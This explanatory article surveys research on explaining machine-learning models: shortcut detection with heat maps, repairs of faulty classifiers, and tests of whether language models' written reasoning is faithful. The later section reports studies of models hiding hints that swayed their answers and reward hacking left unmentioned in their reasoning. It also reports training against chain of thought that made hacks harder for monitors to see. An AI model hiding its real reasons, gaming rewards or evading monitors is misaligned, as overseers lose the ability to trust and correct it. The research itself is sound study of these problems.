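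| Unsuitable inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other subjects | Maps that often looked normal |

The shortcut was the only fault that the heat maps clearly revealed. The model had learned it, because it could tell empty sky from empty bamboo forest with 97% accuracy. The researchers compared the heat maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the background, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient target, which took into account how much importance each method gave to the same background without an animal.

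Guided backpropagation and similar methods pass scores backwards through the network under modified rules. Their maps barely changed when the upper layers lost their trained weights and contained only random numbers, so these maps cannot describe what the upper layers had learned.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw images, predictions and one of three kinds of heat map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The median ratings, one for each kind of map, were 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model, 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the shortcut, and 1, 2 and 1 for the model trained on wrong labels. Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's heat maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected the other faulty models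 mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might depend more on heat maps when they cannot judge the predictions themselves.

### Why people miss unknown shortcuts

A follow-up study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), used shortcuts less obvious than a background of sky or bamboo and tested whether people could find them without knowing what to look for. The models estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, graded X-rays of knees or recognised dog breeds. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of a single class. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

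They confirmed each fault with the same kind of test as the lender's. They took images that the model had assigned to other classes, added the planted signal and counted how many moved to the class that had the signal in training:

spurious score = P(model chooses the class with the signal | it chose another class before the signal was added)

In the lender's case, 450 of 500 applications gives a score of 90%. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if it scored above 85%, and as sound if it scored below 10% for every signal.

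When they knew about the tag and examined tagged images, the heat maps did highlight it. However, the maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. The simplest attribution method, which uses the model's slope, had the following similarities to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag:

| Model | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
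| Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

For dog breeds, the maps highlighted the tag slightly more for the fault-free model than for the faulty one. So a developer who sees a highlighted tag still has to add and remove tags to find out whether the model uses them.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may examine only untagged images, where the attribution maps can't highlight it. On such images, the maps from the faulty and sound models differed considerably, with a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four attribution methods. But a developer has only one of these models, so they don't know what a sound model's maps would look like.

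The study also tested two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and rankings of influential training examples. TCAV measures how strongly a model responds to a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, the faulty and sound models looked alike. The rankings helped when the researchers chose a test image that contained the planted signal. All these methods therefore depend on the user picking the right images or concepts in advance, which is difficult if the shortcut is unknown.

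*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. Explanations that differ between models with and without a shortcut contain some evidence of it. But a developer who has no shortcut-free model for comparison still needs a way to recognise that evidence.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned one group about possible shortcuts and not the other. The median recommendations, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

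| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered participants' rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. They became less confident in the model but didn't reject it. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected it.

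A shortcut can raise a model's score on ordinary accuracy tests, making the model appear to have improved. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added coughs to the "happy" recordings in a data set of emotional speech. The probability that the model scored a random happy recording above a random non-happy one rose from 0.761 to 0.943.

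The same study casts doubt on using the removal test of faithfulness, described earlier, to choose an explanation method. For a model that counted kick drums, SHAP scored best on this test but worst when the researchers compared the explanations with the actual positions of the kicks.

### Confirming suspects by editing text

Explanations are one way to find features that a model may be wrongly relying on. Another is to search the training data, as Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) do in *UNMASK* before testing whether the model uses the features they find. Their main example is a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradictions, with an odds ratio of 2.86. If a third of the pairs without the word are contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it are. This association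 doesn't show that a model trained on the data relies on the word.

UNMASK first gives a language model 5,000 training examples, in batches and without their labels. The language model generates possible superficial patterns and writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK then uses statistical tests to keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. Finally, it checks whether the classifier assigns that label too often to texts that contain the pattern but for which the label is wrong.

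For each remaining pattern, a language model edits texts to remove it without changing the correct answer. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the answer. The effect is the change in the probability that the classifier gives to the suspect label:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

UNMASK confirms a shortcut if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. It found ten patterns in the sentence-pair data and confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two small language models that researchers often use for such tests. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10, but neither model relied on it. A developer who looked only at the data would have spent time fixing a fault that the models did not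 have.

In each of two collections of film reviews, UNMASK found ten words that were strongly associated with positive or negative labels. There were enough examples to test five of the words in one collection and eight in the other, and UNMASK confirmed none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because sentiment words express what the task is meant to measure. They ran this check on only one model, but the result suggests that UNMASK doesn't confirm every correlation it finds.

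An edit that removes "never" may also change the length or style of a sentence, so the edits are not perfectly controlled experiments. When several patterns occurred together, the software usually removed them all at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. In a sample of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct answer. The method also cannot find shortcuts that can't be written as a simple program, such as a general difference in topic or tone. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier research had established which shortcuts they use, so this was mainly a test of whether UNMASK could rediscover known faults.

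### Repairing the model

Deleting a suspect feature may not fix a model, because the model may still get the same information another way. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tested this on concept bottleneck models, which are partly transparent. These models first score an image for concepts that people can understand, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then predict the label from those scores. Six people marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. One of the two data sets, Waterbirds, mostly shows waterbirds on water and landbirds on land.

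The researchers then compared three repairs by their accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of bird and background that the model handles least well:

| Model | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net (concepts are image patches) | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM (concepts are words) | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |

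Removing concepts made the second model worse because it had few others to use. After ordinary retraining, it used "water" instead of "beach", "harbor" and "lake".

CBDebug, the method that Enouen and Galhotra propose, changes the training data so that the background no longer predicts the bird. It trains a small classifier to distinguish the real data from a copy with shuffled labels. If η is the estimated probability that an example comes from the shuffled copy, the example gets the weight

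u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose there are 100 waterbirds, 90 of them on water, and 100 landbirds, 90 of them on land. Shuffling the labels produces about 50 of each combination. For a waterbird on water, η is 50/140 and the weight is 50/90, or 0.56. For a waterbird on land, η is 50/60 and the weight is 5. With these weights, every combination counts as 50 examples, so the background no longer helps predict the type of bird. CBDebug also mixes pictures of the unwanted concepts into some of the training images.

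The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points around the 51.9%, and the participants knew that they were looking for irrelevant concepts. A language model could replace the participants on some data sets. On photographs of celebrities, the repair raised accuracy for the worst group from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five repair methods on five image data sets. They deliberately made the task difficult by giving the model 800 training images in most of the tests, with only 8 images in each of the rarest groups contradicting the shortcut. The best method overall was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which includes most of the debugging loop. Software makes small changes to a photo that the model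 classifies as "not smiling" until the model classifies it as "smiling". If the mouth has changed, the model has used the right feature. If only a watermark has become bolder, a teacher labels the edited photo "not smiling" and adds it to the training data.

The table shows accuracy before and after this repair. The last two columns give the average over the four combinations of class and shortcut, so rare combinations count as much as common ones.

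| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary validation, before | Group average, before | Group average, after CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue, shortcut in both classes | Colour typical of a hospital | 99.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% |
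| Cancer in tissue, shortcut in one class | Colour typical of a hospital | 88.5% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

CFKD came first in six of nine tests and second in two. Bender is one of its developers. The teacher was a model trained on data without the shortcut, and a hospital that had such a model would not need to repair the faulty one. In practice, a human expert would have to judge the edited images, and the study did not test how well people do this. In the last test in the table, CFKD brought no improvement, and a simple method that uses no explanations worked best.

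Most of the other methods require knowing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to identify these images with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups images with similar heat maps so people can examine a few groups instead of thousands of maps. It worked reliably only for the simple squares. In one group of smiling photos, only 20% of the labels it produced were correct, and it produced no usable labels for the shortcut based on gender. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know about the shortcuts could have repeated even their successes.

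SpRAy revealed patterns that Delzer and Bender had not planted. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar in the picture, and some celebrity photos by background colour. These patterns could be previously unknown shortcuts, but the researchers did not test whether the models depended on them.

Even a successful repair may leave much of the fault in place. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT on sentence pairs designed to defeat one of its shortcuts, predicting that a sentence follows from another if it has the same words. Their best repair raised accuracy from about 52% to 65%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. They did better on a collection of online comments, where models had learned to associate mentions of certain demographic groups with abuse. Accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about what earlier researchers had achieved with hand-labelled groups.

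### Faults found in real systems

The pneumonia model mentioned earlier, which linked asthma to a lower risk of death, is a well-known example of a fault in a real project. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) describes how it was found. The project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Neural networks were the most accurate, but nobody could interpret them. A less accurate system that learned written rules produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The team decided the neural networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

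The rule correctly described the data, but recognizing that it was dangerous required knowing how hospitals treat asthma. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project had planned to treat low-risk patients outside hospital, so the model might have denied asthmatics the treatment that kept them alive. Nobody confirmed this with an experiment, which would be unethical because doctors would have to withhold treatment from patients with asthma.

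Caruana (2017) inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same asthma pattern, since it had the same data. He was more worried about other harmful patterns that the rule-based system might have missed, because removing the asthma problem from the network would not have removed them.

Delzer and Bender mention a chest X-ray model for pneumonia that relied on markers in the images. The markers differed between hospitals, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so a marker helped to predict the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found similar faults in chest X-ray models for Covid. They had suspected shortcuts from the start because few training images were available for the new disease, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). In the worst case, a model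 could learn to recognise which data set an image came from and nothing about the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues created and audited hundreds of models, as reported in Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Accuracy fell on new data sets, which indicated that the models had learned something specific to the old ones. The researchers then used explanations to find out what it was. The explanations pointed to features with no medical meaning, such as arrows and other marks on the images.

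However, DeGrave and colleagues warn that new data don't always reveal a shortcut, because some shortcuts also work in other hospitals. For example, if every hospital X-rayed its sickest patients in bed, a model could predict illness from signs of the bed and still pass a test at a new hospital. They conclude that developers should have to use explanations before a medical model enters clinical use. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts That Could Lead to Misdiagnosis* reports that at least one of the faulty models had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether anyone used it on patients. DeGrave thought such models were rarely or never used clinically.

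Delzer and Bender's fifth data set is a more recent case of a shortcut that nobody planted. The task is to classify 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles as dormant or growing. The correct sign is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles are also usually larger, so size can serve as a shortcut. The trained model classified 89.3% of the validation images correctly, but when the test images were grouped by size and stage, it classified only 48.1% of the worst group correctly. CFKD raised this to 66.7%, although the test set contained only about 150 images.

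Some shortcuts that models learn are invisible to people. For *SpurBreast* (2025), Won, De Neve and colleagues trained models on real MRI scans of breast cancer patients, selected so that images with tumours came from scanners of one magnetic strength and images without tumours came from scanners of another. The models reached 99% accuracy on validation images with the same pattern, but only 52% to 55% on images from randomly chosen patients. Ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results. People cannot tell the two types of scan apart by eye, and the difference affects the whole image, so a heat map would have no spot to highlight. The researchers found the fault without explanations, by testing on data that lacked the pattern.

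Explanations are even less likely to help when the model was trained to predict the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a substitute for how ill the patient was. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients got lower scores. The researchers discovered this by comparing scores with patients' illnesses separately for each group. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

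A faithful explanation of this software might have shown that high past costs and many diagnoses raised a patient's score, which most readers would have found sensible. The fault was in the choice of what to predict, and an explanation of how inputs lead to a prediction gives no reason to question that choice.

These cases cannot show how often explanations find faults, because published successes are a selected sample. A team that finds nothing is unlikely to write a paper, and it may never learn of any fault it missed. Some famous successes were also easier than they sound. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a model recognised wolves by the snow, but they had chosen training photos in which every wolf appeared in snow. Experiments with planted faults provide better evidence of the success rate because they record failures as well as successes. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments,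 people who had no warning did not reliably reject the faulty models.

### Would transparent models make debugging easier?

Rudin argues that developers should use transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. With a transparent model, developers have only the model to check, whereas explaining an opaque one adds an explanation that may also be wrong. Rudin also argues that seeing how a model works helps developers notice errors in their data and train a better version, so she doubts that transparent models have to be less accurate in practice. Her three-rule model of re-arrest performed about as well as a proprietary score.

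The pneumonia project supports her argument, since the team noticed the asthma rule only because the rule was readable. At the time, readable models were somewhat less accurate. Caruana and colleagues later narrowed this gap with models that add up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features. In a talk at the University of Pittsburgh, Caruana said that such models were often as accurate as complex ones. Developers can also edit them. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) shows a curve of pneumonia risk by age that needed repair above the age of 100. Developers can repair it by requiring that the risk never fall as age increases.

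One reply to Rudin is that a list of feature weights is unreadable for images such as X-rays, where each feature is a single pixel. Concept bottleneck models are meant to solve this problem, but Enouen and Galhotra found that these models learn shortcuts too. The shortcuts were easier to see because the model listed "beach" as a reason to predict a waterbird, but deleting them was not enough to repair the model.

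Even in a transparent model, a fault is also easy to miss if it looks plausible. The asthma fault stood out because its direction was obviously wrong. Nobody would be surprised if a model of health costs gave higher scores to patients with higher past costs. Transparent models therefore need the same tests on changed inputs and new data as opaque ones.

Nor are a transparent model's coefficients causal effects. The lender could use logistic regression, which is about as transparent as a model can be. Fitted to the 1,000 applicants described earlier, it gives

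log-odds of default = −2.53 + 1.91 × late bill

where "late bill" is 1 or 0. The coefficient means that the odds of default are 6.8 times as high for people with a late bill. Anyone can read this, and it describes the data exactly, yet paying the bill on time would not change the risk at all, because hidden hardship causes both.

Similarly, whether the pneumonia model is correct depends on its use. Caruana points out that it would suit an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the treatment they normally get. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient with asthma home needs to know the risk of death if the patient is sent home, P(death | asthma, do(send home)), which the model does not estimate. Developers can set the asthma term to zero so that the model no longer treats asthma as protective, but zero is also a guess. If asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous,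 the correct term is positive, and developers cannot estimate its size from the hospital's records because doctors treated these patients so aggressively.

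## Language models: tests of the reasons they give for their decisions

Language models now screen job applications, triage patients and advise loan officers. They can write a reason for each decision, but that reason may not describe how the model reached the decision.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates each token from all the text before it. A reason written after the answer therefore cannot have influenced the answer. It is text that plausibly follows an answer such as "Refuse". Models learn to write such text from people's explanations, and often from people's ratings of their output. Neither source contains information about the model's own calculations.

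In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer did not match this process. It described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as people do when they explain addition.

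A language model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, often use them to solve problems they could not solve otherwise. However, the model still processes the whole application along with its reasoning, so an applicant's name can affect the answer directly. The name can also affect which reasons the model gives. For example, the model may mention a gap in employment for one applicant but not for another with the same gap.

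### Changing one cue

In the standard test, researchers change one cue in the input, such as a hint, a name or a group membership. They then check whether the model's answer changes and whether its stated reason mentions the cue.

Suppose an employer's model sorts applications into "invite" and "reject". A tester runs 1,000 applications and then runs them again with names typical of a different ethnic group. Since a language model's answers can vary from run to run, the tester also repeats the original applications unchanged. The counts are invented:

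| Second run | Invite changed to reject | Reject changed to invite | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same name | 30 | 30 | 940 |
| New name | 90 | 20 | 890 |

With new names, 90 invitations became rejections, about 60 more than chance would produce. The tester reads the reasons for those 90 rejections and finds that 3 mention the name or ethnic group. If all 3 are among the 60 rejections that the name caused, the rate at which the reasons mention the cue is

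3 / (90 − 30) = 5%

The model might also give limited experience as a reason for the rejection. The applicant may well have limited experience, but it was the same when the model issued the invitation, so it cannot explain why the two decisions differ. It may still have contributed to the rejection, which the tester could check by adding two years of experience and running the application again.

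Another test changes the reasoning instead of the application. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is missing, the model did not need the missing part to reach it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that the answers in such tests often did stay the same. It also cites Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. This objection matters less to a rejected applicant than to a researcher who wants to understand the model, because the applicant has grounds for complaint if a different name would have led to an invitation.

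### Results with planted hints

Turpin and colleagues (2023) established this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks and biased the prompts, either by making (A) the correct answer to every worked example or by having the user suggest a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

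Another test used questions about two people, with weak evidence pointing to one or the other. The models often gave the stereotypical answer whichever way the evidence pointed. Their explanations relied on the evidence when it fitted the stereotype and dismissed it when it did not.

Those models are long obsolete, and reasoning models do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although it used only one type of hint, a suggestion from the user. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested six types, including a professor's supposed opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and a message presenting the answer as the result of unauthorised access. The researchers counted only cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and corrected for chance as in the example above.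 On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not seem to explain the omissions. The models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to rely on written reasoning in difficult cases. Some chains of thought contain false statements. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) quotes the sentence "I don't see any hints in this question" from a model whose answer depended on one.

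Planted hints are artificial and can reveal only influences that the tester has thought of. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids hints by asking pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. If a model answers "yes" to both and gives a coherent argument each time, the two arguments cannot both come from a consistent comparison. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini gave unfaithful explanations on 13% of the pairs, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

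That is the same Claude model whose reasoning left out three quarters of the hints. The two figures measure different things, so a model may rarely contradict itself on ordinary factual questions and still fail to mention a cue that changed its answer. For decisions about people, this omission is more worrying than a contradiction, because a name or an address is that kind of cue.

### Hiring and medicine

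In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran this test on hiring. They gave commercial and open models CVs with names that suggested the applicant's race and sex. In simple settings, instructions not to discriminate seemed to work. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, but their written reasoning gave no sign of this.

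The researchers then found the directions in the models' internal activity that represented race and sex, and removed them, which usually reduced the differences to below 1%. Because the removal changed the decisions, it confirms that the models had been using this information. An applicant who received only the stated reasons could not have discovered this, nor could an employer who read all of them.

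Medical questions need a broader test because many facts about a patient may legitimately affect the answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to identify the relevant facts in each question and change them one at a time. They measured how much each change affected the answer and compared that effect with how often the model's explanations implied that the fact mattered. An explanation is faithful by this measure if the facts it presents as important are those with large effects on the answer. They found some explanations that were misleading about which evidence had influenced answers to medical questions, and others that left out the influence of stereotypes on answers to questions about social groups.

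A doctor might accept an unfaithful explanation if the evidence it cites supports the diagnosis. But the doctor may also use the explanation to decide whether to trust the model with the next patient. If the explanation cites a blood test but the model relied on the patient's age, the model may misdiagnose a young patient with the same test result.

### Do a model's own counterfactuals hold?

A language model can also write its own counterfactual explanation, which is easy to test by making the proposed change and running the model again. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) did this for several models and judged whether the counterfactuals were valid (the change alters the model's answer) and minimal (the change is no larger than necessary).

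The models rarely proposed a change that altered the answer and was also as small as possible. When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the proposed changes usually altered the answer but were far larger than necessary. When they asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one that was too small to alter the answer.

Suppose a lender's language model refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and would approve the same applicant only at £36,000 or more. The first kind of counterfactual might be "You would have been approved with an income of £90,000." This is true, but the applicant may give up on a loan that was within reach. The second kind might be the same statement with £31,000 as the figure. An applicant who gets a raise to that amount and applies again will be refused.

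The search software described earlier avoids this problem by trying each change on the model. A language model that writes a counterfactual in one go has not tried the change, so it would have to predict its own answer to the altered application. The study found that models did not do this spontaneously, and explicitly instructing them to do so did not significantly improve the results. The researchers leave open whether this is a fundamental limitation.

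Before sending out a counterfactual, a lender can easily test it by running it through the model that made the decision, and can use ordinary search software to look for smaller changes that would also alter the decision. The resulting counterfactual is a true claim about that model, regardless of who or what suggested it.

### Training models to give acceptable reasons

If a model's reasons mention something improper, training the model not to write such things can cause problems. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

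Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The first figure would be misleading by itself. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. The model left roughly 46 of these unmentioned, up from 11, while the number it openly mentioned fell only from 89 to about 80. Anyone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

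This was one small run and not part of any production model, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. But Google also examined a comparable run that calculated the penalty without the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the company reported that it had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, which scores a model's output during training. Redwood Research worries that people could see bad behaviour and wrongly conclude from the model's written reasoning that it was unintentional. It adds that Anthropic's own risk assessment did not rely much on this reasoning.

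Even without a penalty, a model can leave out what it is doing. In the 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers also trained models in settings with a planted flaw that let them earn reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

The same thing could happen to an employer that penalises its model whenever a reason mentions ethnicity. The model can avoid the penalty either by ignoring the applicant's name or by using it without mentioning it. If the name helps to predict the employer's past choices, the model would score better in training by continuing to use it. In the invented example, the 60 rejections would remain, but the 3 reasons that mention the name, the only written evidence of the problem, would disappear.

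A company would do better to penalise the model when two applications that differ only in the name get different decisions, without training it on its reasoning. The blogger thezvi argues more generally in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train a model on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour. Companies will still want polite and lawful letters to applicants. They can have the model write these separately and keep the original reasoning for auditors, but letters from a model trained to make them acceptable are poor evidence of how it reached its decisions.

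### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also try to read a language model's activations directly. These are the long lists of numbers that make up the model's internal state at each step of its calculations. *LatentQA* describes how to train a second model to answer open-ended questions about activations in ordinary language. This training requires examples of activations with correct descriptions, which are hard to get because nobody knows what most activations represent.

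Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. Anthropic explains that a text counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, because there is no direct way to check whether the text is true.

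Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers translated the model's activity into text and found signs that it sometimes treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. They confirmed this with other methods. The texts also contained traits of users that the model could infer from context, such as their gender or occupation. An auditor of a hiring model could look for the applicant's sex in the translated activity even if the written reasoning never mentions it.

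Such a finding would give the auditor a lead but would not prove discrimination, because a model can represent an applicant's sex without using it in the decision. The auditor would still have to change the name and run the model again. The text may also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. A text could include invented details and still contain enough correct information for a good reconstruction.

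These tools are becoming more important because written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, has therefore moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activity into text, but in December 2026 the team judged that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques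 as poorly understood.

Anthropic's team has full access to its models and can check a translation of their activations by experiment. A rejected applicant has no such access and cannot run the experiments. Most employers cannot run them either, because they rent their models from a company that does not show them the activations.

### What stated reasons are still good for

Some researchers think the tests with hints make written reasoning look worse than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these tests treat incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A network combines many influences at once, and no short text can list them all. In the study's experiments, many of the chains of thought that had failed for leaving out a hint passed other tests of faithfulness; for some models, more than half did. The hint could also affect the answer through the written steps,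 which would make those steps part of the real process.

This is a fair correction, but how much an omission matters depends on what the explanation is for. A developer learns something about the model from a reason that correctly names two of the five influences on a decision. But if an omitted influence is the applicant's race, the applicant lacks the one fact that would have supported a challenge. *Lie to Me* makes a related distinction between faithfulness and monitorability, and cites research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because their reasoning left out key factors.

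Written reasoning can also be valuable evidence when it reveals a problem. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring it alongside other safety methods for signs that a model intends to misbehave, though they acknowledge that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. An employer should investigate at once if a hiring model's reasoning includes "the name suggests that the applicant is foreign", but the absence of such remarks is very weak evidence that the decision was unbiased.

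A reason is also useful if someone can check it against the case file. If a language model cites a late phone bill that the applicant paid on time, the applicant can challenge the record without knowing how the model generated that reason. If the model still refuses the application with the corrected file, the late bill was not necessary for the refusal, and the applicant can ask what else counted against them.

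People can contest a stated reason as an argument. An applicant could object that one late bill in ten years is weak evidence of money trouble, or that the lender approved other people with the same record. The merit of these objections doesn't depend on what happened inside the network. People also hold human loan officers to the reasons they give, even though the officers may not know what really influenced them.

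For applicants to be able to contest a refusal, the lender has to stand by the reason it gives. A language model can produce a new reason for the same refusal in seconds, so an applicant who refutes the first may receive a second. The lender should therefore record the reason when it makes the decision, and reconsider the refusal if that reason proves false or inadequate. It should also test whether changing names and other cues changes the model's decisions, since an applicant can only argue with the reasons in the letter.

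## Experiments with decision-makers: when explanations improve judgement

If a model recommends refusing a loan because of a late phone bill, showing the loan officer that reason might help them follow the recommendation when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people cases with known answers and comparing how often they decide correctly with different kinds of help.

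The result depends on what the researchers compare. The figures in this example are invented:

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | 65% |
| Officers who see the model's output | 72% |
| Officers who see the output and an explanation | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Officers who see the model's output with an explanation do 8 points better than officers with no model. The output alone accounts for 7 of those points, and the explanation adds 1. Officers with the explanation still do 2 points worse than the model alone, so a lender interested only in accuracy would let the model decide. Where law or safety requires a person to decide, the comparisons between groups of officers matter more.

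### What the averages show

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. About 4,600 people took part in comparisons between AI with explanations and no AI, and about 7,700 in comparisons between AI with explanations and AI without them.

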